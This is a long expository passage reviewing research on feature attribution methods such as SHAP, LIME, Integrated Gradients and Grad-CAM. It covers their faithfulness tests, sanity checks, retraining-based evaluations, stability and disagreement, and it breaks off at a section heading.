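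In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that using Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) trace the problem more narrowly to the value function. They keep the Shapley formula but base the value function on logical sufficiency. A simple function of this kind is 1 for every coalition that guarantees the prediction and 0 for all others. With this function, each sensor in the alarm example scores 1/3 and the mute switch scores 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

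This removes all the problems in the table above. An irrelevant feature can never turn an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so it always scores 0, while a relevant feature does so at least once and gets a positive score. But the new scores divide credit for guaranteeing the prediction instead of dividing the model's output. They add up to 1 whatever the size of the prediction, and they can't show that a feature counted against it. Checking a guarantee also requires reasoning about all possible inputs, which Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge is computationally demanding. The repair is most useful for finding which features were enough to guarantee a decision.

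### What an explanation rules out

Both criticisms rely on models that behave in ways the scores don't reveal. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user would have to know about a model to exclude such behaviour. They start from the class of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction at one input rules out the models that give a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more.

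They call the explanation informative if it can rule out at least one pattern of predictions by the remaining models on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, since restricting predictions in a tiny region around the input is enough to meet it.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness | A function with limited steepness whose slopes also change at a limited rate |
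| SHAP, marginal rule | Any decision tree, or any sum of one-feature trees | A decision tree of limited depth |

A gradient describes the model at a single point. Adding tiny wiggles to a linear function can give it any slope at that point without noticeably changing its predictions, so the gradient is uninformative unless something rules out the wiggles. SHAP scores depend on a wider area, but only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled input in a region so small that it contains no inputs that share a feature value with the one being explained. The tree can then make any predictions on the sample and still produce the same scores.

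The positive result for SHAP has little practical value. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and the proof takes a sample large enough to exhaust them. A sum of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth up to 600, so the argument would need a sample of about 2⁶⁰⁰ inputs. The explanation is then informative by definition, but the user may learn almost nothing from it.

A user who also knows a limit on how fast the slope changes can draw conclusions about a range of inputs, which the slope at one point does not justify on its own. For example, the slope of x² − x is 1 at x = 1 and changes by 2 for each unit of x. These two facts imply that the slope stays positive within a distance of 1/2 from x = 1, so the output rises with x everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

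Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy all of them and still predict anything on the sampled inputs. But their framework counts only models that the explanations rule out with certainty. It doesn't address whether many explanations could make some models improbable, which is closer to how analysts reason when they plot SHAP scores for a whole dataset.

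Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a reasonable heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional misleading explanation does little harm. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people rely on explanations to infer how the model treats other inputs. For these uses, they recommend providing information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

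### Conclusions that scores can support

Some conclusions need little or no extra knowledge. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a score of 0 to any feature that the model ignores, so a non-zero score proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere among the inputs used in the calculation. For example, when the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer in the question classifier, its score was enough to show that the network used the name, but not how the network would respond to a different one.

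A non-zero score shows that the model uses the feature, but a used feature can also score 0. A test that answers "used" for every non-zero score therefore has a specificity of 1 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0. These add up to 1, as they do for random guessing, so by the worst-case standard of Bilodeau and colleagues the test is no better than guessing, even though its "used" answers are always correct. For questions about local behaviour, scores don't provide even this one-sided evidence, because any score is compatible with either answer.

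The table lists what would make several common readings valid. It assumes exact scores from SHAP with the marginal rule or from Integrated Gradients.

| Reading | When it is valid |
|---|---|
| "The model uses this feature" | The score is not 0 |
| "The model ignores this feature" | The score is 0, the model is linear, and the value differs from its average or baseline |
| "Raising this feature raises the output" | The model is linear, and the score is positive for a value above the average or baseline, or negative for a value below it |
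| "Resetting this feature to its baseline would lower the output by its score" | The model is a sum of one-feature functions, and the scores use a single baseline |
| "This feature alone guarantees the prediction" | The score can't establish this, so the user has to check the model |

When scores are estimated, a small non-zero score doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, because sampling error can give an unused feature such a score. If changing only that feature changes the output, the model uses it. If the output stays the same, the feature may still matter in combination with others, just as muting an alarm has an effect only once a sensor has tripped.

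## Whether attributions reflect what the model computes

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Cancer is much more common in the centre's images, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. If it does, a faithful map would highlight the corner, even though that looks wrong to a person. A map that highlighted the tumour would be plausible but would hide the network's reliance on the timestamp.

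Comparing maps with human judgement measures only how plausible the maps look to people. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME scored 0.93 on a test of whether a map's peak falls on the object, and plain gradients scored 0.56. But LIME did no better than gradients on two of the paper's three measures of how the model's output falls as pixels are removed in order of their attribution scores.

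Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no ground truth to check attributions against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate their importance. A strange map can mean that the method failed or that the model relies on something strange, and the map alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They randomize the model's weights and check whether the map changes, remove the highest-scoring features and check whether the output falls, or build a model whose important features they already know.

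### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same after the network loses everything it learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

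"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods on models with randomized weights, and the table shows the results. Its experiment with shuffled labels gave broadly similar results. The paper did not test LIME or SHAP.

| Method | Change in the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Clear change | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
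| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object stays | Mixed |

Grad-CAM passes, but Guided Grad-CAM fails because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture therefore comes largely from the input image. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation.

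Integrated Gradients keeps the outline for a different reason. It multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose five pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline is black. If the average slopes in the trained network are 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5, the scores are 0, 0, 0.3, −0.8 and 0. Random weights might change the slopes to −0.1, 0.6, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, giving scores of 0, 0, −0.7, 0.4 and 0. Both non-zero scores have changed sign, but a picture that shows only the size of each score still has two bright pixels in the same place.

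This effect inflated the figures in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for Integrated Gradients to the choices to ignore the signs of attributions and to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black and get an attribution of exactly 0 in any network. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero.

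With the signs restored, the correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' scores fell to 0. With the signs removed and the black pixels excluded, it levelled off at about 0.4, close to the 0.42 produced by multiplying the image by random numbers. A viewer who sees only brightness can mistake the shape of the input for evidence about the model, even though the outline is not an error in the scores.

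Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend comparing maps with and without multiplication by the input. Omitting it about halved the similarity between the maps of trained and scrambled image networks, but the scores then no longer satisfy completeness. In a text classifier, scrambling changed the scores with or without the multiplication. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that encode it, and positive and negative terms largely cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains.

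### Objections to the randomization tests

The task itself can make a method's maps similar for a trained and an untrained network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so even a perfect method might give similar maps for both networks. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other object. In their examples, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. Plain gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

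The result of a randomization test also depends on the similarity measure. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result under structural similarity, a common measure that compares local patterns in two images, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. Structural similarity puts smooth maps at a disadvantage. On the ImageNet network used by Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM's structural similarity stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

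*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the attribution maps of a medical image classifier before and after scrambling. The top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, even though the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, changing the layers above cannot make it affect the output. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past each layer, so the class scores can stay much the same after one layer is randomized. In their occlusion test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomization test.

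Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the results of sanity checks depended more on the choice of detector than on the choice of method. Guided backpropagation did badly on one detector but well on EfficientDet, which has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two are identical on EfficientDet.

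Grad-CAM's results vary in the same way. For a crop-disease classifier in *FedXCrop* (2026), the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 after the researchers scrambled the final layer, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 after they also scrambled the middle and early layers. But in the sanity checks of *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), Grad-CAM maps barely changed on two vision transformers. Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that it would pass on newer architectures.

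Researchers still use the test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. Failing the test is a good reason to investigate a method further, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since noise also passes.

### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests compare attribution scores with the model's behaviour. The tester replaces the highest-scoring features with a neutral value and measures how much the output falls. Selvaraju and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared Grad-CAM with occlusion.

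As Sundararajan and colleagues had objected, the output can also fall because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so most of the original drop occurred because the standard network had not been trained on pictures like them.

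Their alternative, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes each method's highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images and then trains new networks. Accuracy should fall furthest for the method that best identifies the important pixels. On three photo datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Squaring the scores, which makes pixels with strongly negative scores count as important too, lifted all three slightly above random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of the image, did far better.

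Retraining creates a new problem because the model being tested is no longer the one that produced the scores. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ carries the same information. An attribution that gives x₁ all the credit is correct, but a model retrained without x₁ can reach the same accuracy using x₂. Zhou and colleagues point out that ROAR would then reject the correct attribution. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide importance and suggest testing several levels of removal.

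ROAR also favours blurry maps, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs, and 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area. A network can probably fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole.

They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to fix other faults in ROAR. Across methods, differences in blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

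This bias probably contributed to the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects. It may also have helped Grad-CAM in the retraining test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Grad-CAM was among the best methods in that test, but when Integrated Gradients chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. The paper's own method performed about as well as Grad-CAM when its maps were smoothed.

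### Planting the answer

Another approach is to test attribution methods on models whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by testing LIME on models simple enough to read. For neural networks, researchers usually alter the training data instead. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks with known relative importance for certain features and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant ones.

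The planted answer can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. Its designers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background, but a network trained on these pictures could also classify them accurately from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted them. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred area, to every picture with a positive label. A network with near-perfect accuracy has to use the artefact, and all of its attribution should fall in the area where the artefact can appear. This also applies to pictures without the artefact, because the artefact's absence is evidence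 for the negative label.

Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On those 70, none of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have put 40% there. Coarse units such as superpixels may account for some of the attribution outside the right area, but they would also blur the evidence for a user looking for an unknown artefact.

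Good results on planted artefacts would not guarantee good results on natural data, where the cues are subtler. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, so the correct attribution is known with certainty, but it concedes that these settings may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

### Rebuilding the model from its attributions

No test of faithfulness has become standard. Sarpong and Commey note that debugging, user trust, regulatory compliance and scientific discovery each require different criteria. Recent work on tabular data, however, gives a clearer idea of how much can be learned from attribution scores.

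Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test whether someone could reconstruct a model's predictions from its attributions. For each feature, they group the training cases by the feature's value and average its attribution scores in each group. The resulting curve shows, for example, how much an income of 40,000 typically adds to the prediction. To predict a new case, they add up the values from each feature's curve. They measure R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that these sums reproduce.

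The table gives averages over 13 real datasets and four types of model. Partial dependence, an older method, sets one feature to each value in turn and records the model's average prediction. The "shuffled" column gives the results after randomly reordering the values on each curve. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. The last column gives the results after stretching or shrinking each curve for the best fit.

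| Source of the curves | R² | R², shuffled | R², rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| Average of the model's own predictions in each group | – | – | 0.781 |

The collapse after shuffling shows that the SHAP and LIME scores contain real information about the model. Rescaling greatly improves LIME's scores because its regression penalises large weights, which makes the effects too small. But the method in the last row uses no attributions, and it does better than LIME and comes within 0.042 of SHAP. Simple averages of the model's predictions therefore provide much of the information needed to do well on this test.

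SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On simulated data with independent features, it did slightly worse than partial dependence, which Selbæk and Hammer prove is the best possible sum of one-feature curves for such data. The test averages scores over many cases, so a method that describes the model well across a dataset could still explain a single case poorly. Revealing interactions between features also can't improve a method's score.

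They warn against a simpler version of the test, which predicts a new case from the total scores of similar cases. SHAP's completeness property fixes those totals, so invented scores with the same totals would predict the new case equally well.

Two other studies from 2026 found partial agreement between attribution scores and model behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* computed a rank-based faithfulness score for many models of similar accuracy. Random attributions score about 0. On housing data, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP scored only 0.29 and LIME 0.31.

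*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The sizes of the SHAP scores and the effects had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28, but the signs of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. This fits the earlier point that a feature's share can be positive even when increasing the feature would lower the output.

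Selbæk and Hammer also tested measures for grading explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then checked how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the attribution scores track the change in output, did so 98% of the time. Their own R² did so 97% of the time. Infidelity, which does something similar with small random changes to the input, usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how far the attribution scores concentrate on a few features, gave the damaged version the better score about two thirds of the time.

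## Whether attributions are stable and agree with one another

Two attributions for what seems to be the same prediction can differ for four reasons: the method uses random sampling, so its scores vary slightly between runs; the input changed a little; the model was retrained; or the attributions come from different methods. A difference between runs of the same method on the same input and model is always error, because nothing that the scores describe has changed. In the other three cases, some or all of the difference can correctly reflect a change in the input, the model or what the method measures.

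### Running the same method twice

LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so their scores vary from run to run. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and TreeSHAP have no random step once the user fixes the baseline or background data.

Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several cases and recorded the three features it selected each time. On their artificial data, different runs selected different features, but on one newsgroup post LIME always selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Results were also consistent for a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. The results probably differ because noise changes the top three only if the third and fourth features have similar scores.

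In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared how much LIME and Kernel SHAP attributions vary between runs. Both methods repeatedly explained a random forest's predictions, based on census data, of whether each of the same 120 people earns more than $50,000. Between two runs, age's share of the total attribution changed by a median of 0.44 percentage points with LIME and 0.09 with Kernel SHAP. When Patel also altered how the model received age, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats.

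Kernel SHAP ran the model 60,000 times in this comparison (1,500 coalitions with 40 background examples each), while LIME ran it 5,000 times. Sampling noise usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so twelve times as many copies would make LIME's scores about 3.5 times more consistent. That would remove most of the gap, so the result reflects typical settings more than the methods themselves.

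### Changing the input slightly

Sarpong and Commey describe a common measure of input sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a given distance. A high value can come from the attribution method. For example, gradient scores can jump where the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly, even though the prediction barely changes. A high value can also occur because the model treats two similar inputs differently.

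Patel's experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. Patel grouped ages into bins and gave the model the midpoint of each person's bin instead of their exact age, leaving the model otherwise unchanged. With three bins of equal width, for example, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41. The table compares the resulting change in age's score with the change between two runs on the original data. A value of 1 means binning changed the score no more than rerunning the method did.

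| Bins for age | Kernel SHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

LIME's higher noise explains part of the contrast, because it makes LIME's ratios smaller. But as a share of the total attribution, Kernel SHAP's change was still 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's. The order of the features hardly changed with either method, and the top three usually stayed the same. The change could therefore alter conclusions based on the sizes of the scores, even though someone who reads only the top of the list wouldn't notice it.

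Patel offers three possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. First, completeness forces SHAP to distribute every change in the output among the features, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Second, LIME fits a straight line across several bins, which may smooth out the steps between them. Third, LIME's noise may hide a real effect. The first explanation has some support, since changes in SHAP's score for age correlated with changes in the predicted probability (0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's mostly did not.

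Kernel SHAP's stronger reaction is not necessarily a fault. Patel proves that binning has exactly the same effect on Kernel SHAP as explaining the original model with a binned input and binned background data. The scores changed because the model received a different age. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) audited a credit-risk model. They sorted 100 loan applicants into five groups, found that SHAP scores varied widely within each group, and concluded that similar applicants get materially different explanations. But changing the inputs by about 1% moved the model's predicted risk of default by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Because the model itself treated near-identical applicants differently, a faithful explanation of it has to be unstable too.

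They also report that the sign of income's score varied between applicants, with the more common sign appearing for only 53% of them. This variation need not indicate instability, since even in a linear model the sign depends on whether a person's income is above or below the average.

### Retraining the model

Two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on different features, especially if the features are collinear. Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this rules out an ideal ranking. They consider each feature's importance across a dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP score, and three properties that a ranking could have:

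- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, and one trained model gives income the higher score while another gives the debt ratio the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. Whichever feature that is, the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once.

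Caraker and colleagues checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Its only premise is that training can produce models that rank the two features in opposite orders, so its practical importance depends on how often this happens. They show that the premise holds if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and treats them alike, because swapping the features' roles in one model gives another that is just as accurate. By contrast, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what one can learn from scores about a single model.

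Correlation alone does not make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable.

The paper's numerical bounds need more assumptions. In one formula for boosted trees, the leading feature of a correlated group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is their correlation. The formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to its split count, and that split counts follow an idealised pattern. At ρ = 0.9, it gives a ratio of 5.3, but the ratios of split counts in actual trees were between 1.3 and 2.5. The Lean proof confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions,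 but it is no evidence that they describe real trees.

### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 departed from their usual order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

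A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could cross the threshold, some by chance. The survey does show that datasets commonly contain correlated features of similar importance, and that a single model's ranking often can't establish which matters more.

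Retraining a model can change its attributions much more than sampling noise does. For neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs were unstable across 20 retrained networks. Recomputing one network's Kernel SHAP scores with new background samples of 50 cases left 11% of pairs unstable, and with samples of 200 cases the share fell to 4%. Larger background samples would therefore have made each network's scores more precise without making the networks agree.

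Explanations of single predictions can also change when a model is retrained. In a simulated lending system with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given for a rejection differed across 25 retrained models for 43% of rejected applicants. Each reason could be correct for its own model, but an applicant would still have good grounds to doubt advice that depended on a random seed.

### Averaging over many models

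The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train 25 or more models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie if the averages are too close to separate. This gives up completeness to gain stability. For two features, the test for a tie is

Z = d / (s / √M)

where d is the average difference between their scores, s is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and M is the number of models. If Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, the features count as tied.

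The closer two features are in importance, the more models are needed to rank them. To get the order right about 95% of the time, the number of models, M, has to be at least 2.71 × (s/d)², where d is the average difference in importance and s is the standard deviation of that difference. If the average difference is 0.35 standard deviations, 23 models are enough. If it is 0.15, about 120 are needed, and if the features are equally important, no number of models will produce a meaningful order.

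In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced swaps between correlated features to under 1% in one experiment, and from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. The two measures of tumour size were harder to separate. They still swapped places in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. They never swapped between averages of 50, but that may be because the researchers had trained only 50 models for this test, which gave them only one average to compute. Their formula suggests averaging about 120 models for this pair.

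Attributions averaged over retrained models describe what the training procedure tends to learn. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, but less useful for explaining a decision to a rejected applicant, because one particular model made that decision and the average may not describe that model. For debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting that model's own scores with a warning about unstable pairs.

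### Comparing different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of the interviewees said that the sizes of scores from different methods are not comparable. They instead compared which features each method ranked highest, the order of those features, and the signs of their scores.

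The researchers turned these criteria into measures of agreement. Suppose two methods give the following top four features for a loan decision, with the sign of each score in brackets:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Debt (−) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Job (+) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two of these, debt and age, also have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.5. Only income has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.25. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two other measures compare the order of all the features, or of a set the user chooses.

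Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image segments and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The study used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement.

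Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On tabular data about defendants and borrowers, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes. The other two estimate each feature's share of the output, so they also take into account how far the feature is from its baseline.

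### How practitioners settle conflicts

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. The most common reasons they gave were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

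Choosing an attribution method by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model. Relying on a method's reputation avoids that problem but ignores whether the method answers the question at hand.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but there is no sign of an accepted procedure in these answers.

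### When disagreement is an error

The credit-risk audit shows why a summary of agreement can mislead. SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features, but the model had only 17 features, so two random lists of 10 would share about 6 on average. The two methods' orderings of the 8 shared features had a rank correlation of 0.43, too low to distinguish from chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

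The choice of method affected the feature rankings more than the choice of model did. When Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to each of the five models in their system, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.78.

Two correct methods can produce such a reversal. Consider a linear model with two independent yes-or-no features, one rare with a large coefficient and one common with a smaller coefficient. SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from its average. For a rare feature, that distance is small for most people. LIME compares the applicant's value with the other possible value, so its score is the full size of the coefficient.

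| Feature | Share of people with it | Coefficient | Average absolute SHAP score | Average absolute LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Common | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

SHAP ranks the common feature first, while LIME ranks the rare one first. SHAP's ranking shows which feature accounts for more of the differences between people's predictions, and LIME's shows which feature would change a prediction more if its value were different. A similar difference may explain the result for home ownership, although the audit does not test this. The credit-risk system averages the two sets of scores, which gives a number that measures neither of these.

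Sarpong and Commey propose checking for such differences before treating a disagreement as a conflict. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. The analyst then compares their baselines and value functions, since switching between the marginal and conditional rules can by itself change the Shapley values. Finally, the analyst reruns each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

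Whether such a difference indicates an error depends on the methods being compared. Kernel SHAP and the interventional version of TreeSHAP estimate the same Shapley values if they use the same background data and explain the same output. If they still disagree after enough sampling, the software or the setup has an error. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly from the same baseline, as they did for min(x₁, x₂), because they divide the credit by different rules.

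Agreement between methods is limited evidence that their attributions are correct, because the methods can share flaws. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, both run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, so the model's odd behaviour on those inputs can distort both. A model's owner can also deliberately make its attributions misleading.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This could help a developer who needs explanations that don't conflict. But it produces a different model, so it can't show which of the conflicting explanations was right about the original.

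## Whether attributions help people judge models

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution even when it is faithful and stable. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a way to decide whether to trust a prediction or a whole model, and they tested it on people, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with Grad-CAM. The SHAP paper's sickness-score study tested only whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. The LIME and Grad-CAM results were encouraging, but none of these studies had a separate group that saw no explanation. Later studies used harder tasks and found much smaller benefits.

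### The founding studies

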